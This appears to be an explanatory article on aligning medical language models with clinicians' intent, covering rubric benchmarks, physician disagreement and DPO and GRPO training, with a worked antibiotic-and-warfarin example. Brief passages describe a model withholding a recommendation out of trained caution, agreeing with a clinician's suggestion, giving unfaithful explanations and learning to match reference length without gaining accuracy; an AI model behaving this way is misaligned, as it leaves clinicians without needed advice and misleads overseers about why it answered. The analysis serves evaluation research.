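# Aligning medical language models with clinicians' intentions and making their answers interpretable

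## What clinicians ask of a medical language model

A medical language model is a program that reads and writes text and has been trained or adapted for clinical work. Clinicians type questions in ordinary language, or a hospital's record system sends the model a patient's notes, and it returns an answer, a summary, a draft letter or a proposed diagnosis. Aligning the model means making its answers serve what clinicians are trying to do. Making the answers interpretable means letting readers see what they are based on and, as far as possible, how the model reached them.

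### How the models work

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one token at a time.

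Training usually starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous body of text, including medical writing, and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The network learns a good deal of medicine because it is hard to predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook without it. But the penalty depends only on how well the network predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

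Fine-tuning on examples comes next. Developers collect questions with good answers, often from professionals, and train the network on them so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing documents. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another program scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. In medicine, it may come from a clinician's choice between two answers, a rubric (a list of checkable criteria with points), or a known correct diagnosis. A requirement missing from both the examples and the reward has little direct influence on the model, so developers first need to find out what clinicians want.

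A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so they will not include a later change to a drug label. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches documents such as journal articles, guidelines or the patient's own record and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. This often improves results on hard problems because each written step becomes input for the next.

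Because the model generates text from probabilities, it can state something false as fluently as something true. It can give a dose that appears on no label, report a blood result that is not in the chart, or cite an article that does not exist. Researchers call these errors fabrications or hallucinations. Retrieval makes them less likely by giving the model source text to draw on, but the model can still misread a passage or cite it for a claim that the passage does not support.

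### What clinicians use them for

Clinicians in 2026 use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of over 80% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarise charts. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. These figures are self-reported and include AI of every kind, though most AI summarising and drafting of text now relies on language models.

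Figures for particular products are harder to find. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical queries. Developers of general-purpose models have since moved towards the same market. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes a free version of ChatGPT for verified US clinicians that searches peer-reviewed sources, cites them, and provides reusable templates for referral letters and patient instructions.

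A model inside a hospital can also read the patient's chart. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its record system. The assistant runs Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model on the hospital's own computers and retrieves information from patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, summaries, information retrieval and note drafting made up over 70% of interactions. After the pilot, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per user per month.

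Developers have also built models that ask patients about their symptoms and pass a history to the clinician. Physicians are divided on whether patients should consult AI on their own. In the American Medical Association survey, 40% wanted patients to use AI at least sometimes to interpret new symptoms before a visit, and 35% wanted them to do so rarely or never.

The same physicians rated what would help them adopt an AI tool, and 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate the tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. When they ranked regulatory actions that would increase their trust, 31% put clear rules on liability first, more than chose any other action. Physicians who may be held liable for an AI tool's mistakes have reason to want to check its answers.

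### A question about an antibiotic

A 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 28 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A healthy young adult's is around 100. Her symptoms suggest a bladder infection, and a junior doctor asks a language model which antibiotic to give. The model recommends against trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because it strengthens warfarin's effect, and against nitrofurantoin, because her kidney function is too low. It proposes a single 3-gram dose of fosfomycin.

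Drug labels and guidelines support this answer, with more qualifications than a short reply would carry.

Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin stays in the blood longer, clotting slows further and the risk of bleeding rises. How strongly to word the warning is less clear. For warfarin, the US label for the tablets, Sun Pharmaceutical Industries' *BACTRIM™ sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim DS (double strength) tablets and tablets USP* (2024), recommends monitoring the patient's clotting time and INR, a standardised measure of it. The label's list of interactions uses the word "contraindicated" only for dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug. But a general instruction just above the list is to avoid giving Bactrim with drugs that CYP2C9 breaks down, which include warfarin. The American Geriatrics Society is stricter for older patients and advises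 avoiding the combination, according to a summary of its guidance, *Beers Criteria for Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults*. A fair reading of these sources would be "Avoid if there is a reasonable alternative, otherwise monitor closely", since "Contraindicated with warfarin" would overstate what they advise.

Her kidneys are also a reason for caution. The US label for the injected form of the drug, which the FDA lists as revised in February 2025, halves the dose when creatinine clearance, another measure of kidney function, is between 15 and 30.

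Nitrofurantoin works only if the kidneys secrete it into the urine. When they secrete it poorly, less of the drug reaches the infection and the risk of side effects goes up. The UK medicines regulator set the current British limit in *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014). It rules out nitrofurantoin below an eGFR of 45, except for a short, cautious course at 30 to 44 when the bacteria are probably resistant to several other drugs. The patient's eGFR of 28 is too low even for that exception. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, applies the same threshold.

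American sources use different thresholds, based on creatinine clearance, which is usually calculated with the patient's weight. A copy of the US label at Medthority contraindicates the drug below a clearance of 60. The geriatric criteria, as they appear in the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Antimicrobial Agents Included in the American Geriatrics Society’s 2023 Updated Beer’s Criteria*, advise against it below 30. A heavier woman with an eGFR of 28 could have a clearance somewhat above 30, in which case the geriatric warning would not apply, but she would still be well below the label's limit of 60. The model's conclusion still holds, but a sentence that gives a single threshold without naming the country and the measure is easy to get wrong.

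Fosfomycin is the least settled part of the answer. NICE lists it, along with pivmecillinam, as a second choice when the first choices are unsuitable, while a US review, *Acute Uncomplicated UTIs in Adults*, includes it among the first-line options for women. Product information from the Swedish Medical Products Agency advises against it in renal impairment only when creatinine clearance is below 10. However, the manufacturer Zambon reports in its US package insert that the drug's half-life rose from 11 hours to 50 as kidney function fell from moderately to severely impaired, and that less of the drug reached the urine, where it has to act. These sources also concern uncomplicated infections, and it is a matter of judgment whether an infection in a woman with kidneys this poor still counts as uncomplicated.

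Switching to fosfomycin doesn't remove the warfarin problem either. The product information that Region Östergötland, a Swedish health authority, gives clinicians includes many reported cases in which drugs of warfarin's type had a stronger effect in patients on antibiotics, so the doctor should still check her INR. A British doctor might well ask about trimethoprim on its own, which NICE recommends as a first choice where resistance is unlikely. This avoids sulfamethoxazole, the component that inhibits CYP2C9, but Sun Pharmaceutical Industries warns that trimethoprim can raise blood potassium in patients with poor kidney function even at recommended doses.

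### Three questions about one answer

Someone reviewing a medical language model's reply could ask whether it is what the doctor wanted, where each statement in it comes from, and why the model produced it. These questions need separate answers for a language model, whereas a trusted colleague who gives good advice can usually also say where it came from and why they gave it.

Clinician intent here means what a competent clinician wants the answer to achieve in this case, including requirements that nobody states, such as safety, urgency and local practice. The doctor asked only for the name of a drug, and may not have mentioned warfarin if the model could read the chart, but a competent clinician would still want the answer to take it into account. They would also want to be told that fever could mean the infection has reached the kidneys, which changes the choice of antibiotic, and that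 signs of sepsis call for referral to hospital. They might even want the answer to address whether the patient needs an antibiotic at all, since NICE does not recommend treating bacteria in the urine of a woman who is not pregnant and has no symptoms.

A statement is traceable if a reader can find and check its source, either in the literature or in the patient's record. "Her eGFR is 28" should lead to a dated laboratory result, and "Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable below 45" to a guideline. The recommendation against nitrofurantoin depends on both statements, so a reader with both sources can check the reasoning. The reader can also see if the laboratory result is eight months old.

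The remaining question is what in the input or the model's training led it to this answer and not another. A citation does not settle this, because a model can arrive at a recommendation for one reason and then attach a source that happens to support it.

A reply can pass one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose the model gives the doctor useful advice, recommending fosfomycin with an INR check, and gives her kidney function and her warfarin as the reasons for choosing the drug. But the article it cites for the interaction does not exist, and the explanation is false because the model would have recommended fosfomycin to any woman with a bladder infection, regardless of her kidney function or other medicines.

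Suppose a model accurately describes four antibiotics, links each statement about them to the right passage of the right drug label, and concludes that the evidence favours none of the four. The doctor still does not know what to prescribe, and the model may have left out a recommendation more because training rewarded caution than because of the evidence.

A reply might rule out nitrofurantoin because of her kidneys and so recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. If a researcher runs the question again with a normal eGFR and the model switches to nitrofurantoin, that is good evidence that the choice depended on the kidney result, as the model had written. The advice is still poor because it overlooks the warfarin, and it cites no source.

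### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what caused the model to give its answer. A clinician can judge only plausibility from reading the explanation, because checking faithfulness requires studying the model, for example by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

Suppose the junior doctor had added, "I was thinking of fosfomycin," and the model agreed, citing the kidney function and the warfarin. A pharmacist would have no objection to that explanation. But if the researcher deletes the doctor's remark and the model recommends a different drug, the remark was part of the cause and the explanation left it out. The model's chain of thought may also be incomplete. It is generated text, even though it reads like a record of the model's deliberation, and experiments have found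 cases where it omits something that changed the answer.

Deleting a fact from the chart may not show whether the model relied on it. If the researcher deletes warfarin and the model still recommends against trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, warfarin may still have contributed to the original recommendation. The patient's kidney function is also a reason for caution with that drug, and either fact might have been enough on its own. The researcher would have to remove the two facts separately and together before saying much about what each contributed.

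Knowing what drove a model's recommendation helps a doctor predict how the model will answer next time. If the kidney result drove it, the doctor has some reason to expect the model to respond to the next patient's kidney result. If the doctor's own suggestion drove it, a tired colleague who writes "I was thinking of nitrofurantoin" about the same woman may also get agreement, with an explanation that reads just as well. The cause arguably matters less to the patient when a clinician has checked a single answer line by line and found the advice right and the sources sound, since doctors already prescribe plenty of drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

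## Writing down what clinicians want

Before developers can train a model to answer the junior doctor's question about the antibiotic, they have to describe a good answer in a form a program can use. They need to decide whose wishes to record, and whether to record them as example answers, choices between answers, or lists of criteria.

### Whose intent counts

Several parties have a stake in the reply about the woman on warfarin. The doctor wants the name of a safe drug. The patient may care most about being free of pain by tomorrow, or about avoiding another trip for a blood test. The hospital wants its doctors to prescribe drugs it stocks. The people who write guidelines want similar patients to get similar treatment.

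Developers usually rely on a panel of physicians who have never met the patient. The panel can judge safety but has to guess at local practice and what the patient wants. Some developers also write national rules into the standard. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of 2,500 cases. The physicians who wrote it could draw on 73 general criteria. One ranks Chinese guidelines first, East Asian ones second and European or American ones lower. Another rules out drugs that China's regulator has not approved. A model trained to that standard could work well for doctors in China but give poor advice in other countries, such as Britain.

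Physicians also differ in their values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each language model answered every dilemma ten times, and in 82% of cases the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times.

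The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each decision-maker gave to four principles of medical ethics. The pooled physicians gave 43.7% of the weight to autonomy, meaning respect for the patient's wishes. Four of the twelve models gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. A hospital that used one of those four would give all its patients advice that weights their wishes much less than these physicians did. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on labels for which option serves which principle, and pairs of physicians who relabelled the cases agreed only 59% of the time. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians stayed mostly the same after the relabelling. No patients took part, so the 43.7% reflects only physicians' views of how much patients' wishes should count.

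### Ideal answers, preference pairs and rubrics

The most direct method is to ask clinicians to write the answer they would want. An ideal answer shows the length, tone and order they prefer as well as the content. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six experts independently answered each question. Their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. But an ideal answer is only one of several good answers, and it doesn't show which sentences matter most. For example, an ideal answer that recommends fosfomycin doesn't show whether pivmecillinam would have been just as good.

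Clinicians also leave things out when they write answers. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and had other physicians grade the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, about a third. Physicians may skip points that their colleagues think necessary, or people who write criteria may ask for more than any clinician would put in a reply. Both seem likely, and either way the answers and the criteria reflect different standards.

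A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with a label showing which one the judge prefers. Choosing between answers is much quicker than writing one, and it can capture qualities that a clinician recognises but would struggle to describe. But the label doesn't record why the answer was preferred, and the preferred answer may still be bad. For example, if both answers overlook that the patient takes warfarin, the clinician can only pick the better of two dangerous answers.

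A rubric makes the reasons explicit, so a grader can check one criterion at a time and a critic can object to a particular line. It omits anything its author did not think of, and it is expensive to write from scratch. Zheng and colleagues report that each case took 8 to 16 physician-hours, including writing the case itself, plus 2 to 4 for independent review. The benchmark cost about 1.6 million yuan to build.

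### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries worked on its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. A language model generated most of the conversations from scenarios that physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation. The median rubric has 11 criteria. Many conversations also have one or more of 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated for critical behaviour such as sending emergency patients to hospital.

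Each criterion belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication, and following instructions. It is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for behaviour that the physicians want models to avoid. A grader model, which is a language model used as an examiner, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for one answer is then:

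score = (points for all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (total positive points available)

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that makes a clinical assistant, shows the rubric for answering a clinician whose haemophilia patient has falling blood pressure and keeps bleeding into a joint. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call anyone, so it received 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

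Papers differ in how they average negative scores such as that −0.12. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which sets out the official procedure, keeps negative scores for single answers and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) does the same for HealthBench Professional, a later companion benchmark for clinicians' work. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to 0 before averaging. A model that scores 1.0 on one question and −0.5 on another averages 0.25 by the official method and 0.5 by theirs, so harmful answers lower its average less under their method.

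### Four answers to the warfarin question

Suppose a physician writes four criteria for the question about the antibiotic, worth 20 points in all, and four models reply.

- Answer A warns against trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because of the warfarin, rules out nitrofurantoin because of the patient's kidneys and proposes fosfomycin. It does not mention checking her INR.
- Answer B gives the same two warnings and names no drug.
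- Answer C warns about the interaction with warfarin and stops there.
- Answer D recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at a lower dose because of her kidneys, and an INR test at her next routine warfarin appointment. It does not mention the interaction.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the interaction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Uses kidney function | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
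| Names a suitable alternative | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans a clotting test | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

C and D have the same score, but D is much more dangerous. A doctor who reads C still has to find a drug and might wrongly settle on nitrofurantoin, but at least knows about the warfarin. A doctor who follows D prescribes the combination that can make the patient bleed. The INR test may catch the problem if it is done soon enough, but D earns the criterion's 2 points whether the appointment is in three days or six weeks.

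The physician can fix this by adding the criterion "Recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without warning about warfarin", worth −10 points. D now has 8 − 10 = −2 points and a score of −0.10. The other three scores stay the same, because negative points do not enter the total available. Giving the interaction more than 8 points would also separate C from D, but it would penalise an answer that recommends fosfomycin and a prompt INR test without explaining the interaction, even though that answer would keep the patient safe. With only a positive criterion, an answer that leaves out a warning loses the same points as one that gives harmful advice.

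Other benchmarks handle errors differently. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), an omission gets no points on some groups of criteria, and an error subtracts half the criterion's points. If a grader counted D's recommendation as an error on both the interaction and the alternative, D would lose 4 points for the first and 2 for the second, and end with 2 out of 20. This system doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular mistake, but the grader has to tell an error from an omission.

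Zheng and colleagues score an answer zero if it meets fewer than 10 of their 30 criteria. An answer that meets 10 scores 1/21, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. They chose 10 because the physicians' own answers met roughly that many. The threshold prevents a model from earning a respectable average by meeting a few easy criteria per case. An answer like D would still score points if it met enough other criteria, because all 30 count equally and none is negative. The team leaves penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

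### How ClinAlign collected its rubrics

Writing rubrics by hand for every training question would cost too much for most developers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost by having a language model write the first drafts. They started with 103,575 questions from public datasets in which users had compared two models' answers, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Three physicians independently labelled the better answer to each question. They agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, with a kappa of 0.47 across all three. Their labels matched the original users' labels 60% to 64% of the time.

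GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked items that were wrong, unclear or missing, and a second physician audited the changes. If either physician did not accept the rubric, it went through another round. The physicians accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 9.3% in the third. GPT-5.1 then put the accepted rubrics into a standard format, and the team called the result HealthRubrics.

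The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, at $24 an hour. That is about five and a half minutes of physician time and $2.16 per question, even though at least two physicians had to read each question and its list of criteria. At that speed, it is hard to know how much of a rubric reflects what physicians want and how much is what GPT-5.1 proposed and nobody objected to. Reviewers are better at noticing a wrong item than a missing one. The drafting instructions also asked only for criteria in positive form, so the drafts had no equivalent of the −10 that separates answer D from answer C.

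The method costs $2.16 per question, but it needs physicians for every new one. Lyu and colleagues therefore condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles, called HealthPrinciples. With physicians, they first sorted medical questions by urgency, whether information is missing and could be obtained, whether the user is a professional, and which of 21 kinds of task the user wants done. They then assigned each rubric to the categories it fitted. Within each category, software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in one sentence, handling roughly 60 criteria at a time. After up to three rounds, physicians edited the remaining sentences until they agreed on them.

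For a new question, GPT-5.1 picks the categories, looks up their principles (22.9 on average) and turns them into a rubric. The team produced rubrics for 16,872 more questions this way, and they work about as well in training as the ones physicians edited. However, the principles are less specific than a rubric a physician writes for a particular patient. The description of the medication safety category calls for attention to kidney impairment and the patient's other drugs, whereas a physician writing a rubric for a patient on warfarin would name the drug. GPT-5.1 has to get from the general principle to warfarin itself, or the rubric will reward any answer that mentions interactions in general.

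### Where physicians disagree

Physicians' judgments are useful only if they agree to some extent. HealthBench's developers also published 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed them to find where disagreement comes from. The judgments cover 29,511 pairings of one answer with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

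The researchers first divided up the variance in the physicians' yes-or-no labels. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, so few graders were habitually strict or lenient, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained, and accounting for the physician's specialty, the wording of the criteria and the topic of the conversation did little to reduce it.

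The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences in quality between answers. For example, one answer may plainly tell the patient to call an ambulance while another plainly does not, and every physician grades both correctly. The overall disagreement rate implies that conflicting grades for the same answer still make up roughly 60% of all the variance in the labels. Physicians who disagree on one answer may well agree on the next.

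Missing context was the most useful predictor of disagreement between graders. A separate group of physicians had labeled a subset of 8,526 cases by whether the question lacked context that someone could have supplied, involved real medical uncertainty, or neither. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with missing context and 13.2% of the cases with neither problem, an odds ratio of 2.55. They disagreed on 13.4% of the cases where medicine had no clear answer, almost the same rate as for cases with neither problem. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer should admit doubt. But if a question leaves out the patient's kidney function, one grader may want the model to ask for it while another accepts advice that covers both normal and impaired function.

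Adding the missing facts to the question would probably reduce physicians' disagreement only a little, because missing context explains about 3% of the variation in it. Some of that effect may also come from the criteria, because physicians disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, on criteria about whether the model should have sought more context.

Another limit is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, there is no way to tell whether one made a mistake or physicians in general are divided. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also cannot show how often a physician would grade the same case differently a second time.

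One of the measures in the analysis is the share of pairs of graders who disagree:

pairwise disagreement = 2 × (number of yes votes) × (number of no votes) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of graders. For a two-to-one split, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 1 ÷ (3 × 2) = 2/3, because two of the three pairs of physicians disagree. With two graders, the measure can only be 0 or 1. A one-to-one tie therefore counts as total disagreement, though a third vote would always lower the measure to 2/3.

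By the same formula, if ClinAlign's physicians split two to one on 44.8% of questions, their average pairwise disagreement was 0.448 × 2/3, or about 30%, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed with the lay users 60% to 64% of the time, only somewhat less often than with each other. With two answers to choose from, 70% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.40 at most, so the reported 0.47 is puzzling. Letting physicians call some pairs a tie could explain the higher value, but Lyu and colleagues describe only unanimous and two-to-one results.

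### What to do with a split vote

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to go with the majority, as Lyu and colleagues did. This gives training software the single label it needs, and it works well when the dissenting physician has misread something. But it records a two-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one, and in their study it overruled one of the three physicians on nearly half the questions.

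A developer can instead tie each criterion to a published guideline. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians chose and weighted its criteria without stating the evidence behind them, and generates its own rubrics from guidelines. In practice, physicians' criteria often agree with guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, used a language model with manual checks to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines. It found that guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. They did not address another 67, and acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. The remaining 150 were about matters such as formatting or asking for more information.

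Guidelines are most useful for facts such as the kidney-function limit for nitrofurantoin, provided the rubric names which country's guideline it uses. They help less with questions on which specialists tend to disagree. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), one oncologist agreed with the reference labels for all 50 cancer cases, while another agreed with only 34. Fifteen of the 16 disagreements were about whether there was enough information to decide or how to get the best treatment for the patient.

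The third option is to keep the disagreement. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians judged how urgently each of 667 patients needed care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. They could mark two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. For the 217 cases on which the physicians were seriously divided, the benchmark stores the full range of their judgments instead of a single correct answer. Developers can then distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with two of the five physicians. Another physician who reviewed 20 of the most divided cases agreed with the panel's middle judgment on only 6, so a single label for these cases would have been close to arbitrary.

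Keeping the spread of physicians' judgments requires more graders per case, and the patient still needs one recommendation. It makes sense to do this only where physicians remain divided once they have the missing facts and the relevant guideline. For example, physicians could reasonably disagree about whether fosfomycin meets the warfarin rubric's seemingly factual criterion "Names a suitable alternative" for a woman with an eGFR of 28. If three of five accept it, the answer could receive 2.4 of the 4 points, with the vote recorded.

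## Training a model on clinicians' judgments

Developers fine-tune a model on ideal answers, use direct preference optimization on preference pairs, and use reinforcement learning when they have a rubric and a program that can apply it. Many teams combine two or three of these methods.

### Fine-tuning on written answers

Fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, but only on the tokens of a good answer to a question. Software adjusts the weights to reduce the total, which is called the loss:

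loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given the question and the preceding tokens. The sum runs over all tokens in the answer. Software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The training loss weights all tokens equally, so "because" carries the same penalty as "Avoid" if the model gave both the same probability. Training also uses no examples of bad answers, so a model can learn to write like a careful physician without learning which mistakes matter most.

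Lyu and colleagues tried fine-tuning before they trained on rubrics. They split HealthBench at random into 3,000 conversations for training and 2,000 for testing. For each training question, GPT-5.1 read the rubric, a draft answer and the physician's ideal answer, then wrote three answers. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on these 9,000 examples. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, mostly during the first of two passes through the data. Its score on the test questions fluctuated without lasting gain.

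Other teams' results conflict. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found fine-tuning weak. A model fine-tuned on experts' answers scored 20.4% on held-out HealthBench questions, compared with 34.8% after reinforcement learning with physicians' rubrics. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on ready-made answers from a public rubric dataset raised its HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, slightly more than any reinforcement learning method in the comparison. The same model lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam. Scores from different papers are not comparable, because the graders and starting models differ. The result of the pilot by Lyu and colleagues probably reflects those 9,000 answers more than fine-tuning in general.

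### Direct preference optimization

A developer with preference pairs can train a separate model to predict which answer clinicians prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate model and adjusts the weights on the pairs themselves. For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)] )

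The preferred answer is y⁺ and the other is y⁻. The model in training gives a whole answer the probability p, and a frozen copy from before training gives it p_ref, so each fraction shows how much training has changed the probability of that answer. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that developers choose.

Before training, both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, and β is 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logarithms widens, but more and more slowly, so pairs that the model already separates well have less effect on the weights. With a smaller β, the model has to move further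 from the frozen copy to reach the same loss.

The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so a model that halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the other's to an eighth also gets a loss of 0.63.

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to a very small model with 0.1 billion weights, using right and wrong answers to medical exam questions as the pairs. Training greatly widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers, but accuracy hardly changed. At least at this size, DPO strengthened distinctions the model could already make but taught it little new medicine.

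### When the preferred answer differs in style

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every token contributes to the DPO loss. Two chest X-ray reports may differ in only one important word, such as "left" or "right", but the loss gives that word no extra weight.

The usual way of building medical preference pairs makes this worse. Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers often use an existing expert text as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the rejected one. The two differ in style as well as medical content. For example, the experts who answered WHBench's questions wrote much less than models do, so a model could lower the loss on most such pairs by writing shorter answers.

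In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that models that read medical images as well as text copied the length of expert references when trained with them as the preferred answers. The models got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but their medical accuracy did not improve. The researchers then had three trained models score the same X-ray reports and checked which had raised the probability of the medical words the most. The model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) did so in only 14% of correct reports, compared with a third if the three models had split them evenly. It raised the probability of the non-medical words the most in 36%.

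The method builds each preference pair by changing only the wrong medical words in the model's own answer or, if the answer is correct, by inserting a plausible error. Both answers therefore have the same style, and the loss counts only the words that differ. The method also shows the model a copy of the image with noise over the relevant area and reverses the preference, which penalises the model for naming the right finding when the evidence for it is gone.

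Training becomes unstable because so few words carry the signal. The team therefore penalized the trained model for diverging from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They measured it in both directions. One discourages the model from dropping wording that the original would have used, and the other discourages it from producing text that the original would have given a very low probability. Without this penalty, the score for report quality fell by 22 points.

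Across tests, the full method averaged 69.7 on one model, compared with 64.5 for ordinary DPO, and 67.4 on another, compared with 62.7. An earlier method that also counts only the differing words, but does not alter the image, reached 68.2 on the first model, so much of the benefit on that model seems to come from the text. Another word-level method scored 3 points below DPO on the first model and 3 above it on the second. Rewarding the right words helps only if the rest of training keeps the model stable. These experiments all involved images, but the DPO loss is the same for text, so a text-only model trained on physicians' short answers could have the same problem.

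### Reinforcement learning with a rubric

The usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with rubrics is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several of the model's answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Suppose a model wrote all four answers to the question about the woman on warfarin, and a grader gave them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Software converts each score into an advantage:

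advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.212, so the advantages are about 1.41 for answer A, 0.47 for B, and −0.94 for both C and D. The update makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely, and it pushes A's tokens three times as strongly as B's. On similar questions, the model will then be a little more likely to warn about warfarin, take the kidneys into account and name a drug.

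Answer D recommended the dangerous combination, but the update discourages it no more than it discourages C, which only stopped too soon. With the extra criterion worth −10 points, D scores −0.10 and the advantages become 1.13, 0.60, −0.20 and −1.53. The update now discourages D the most and C only slightly.

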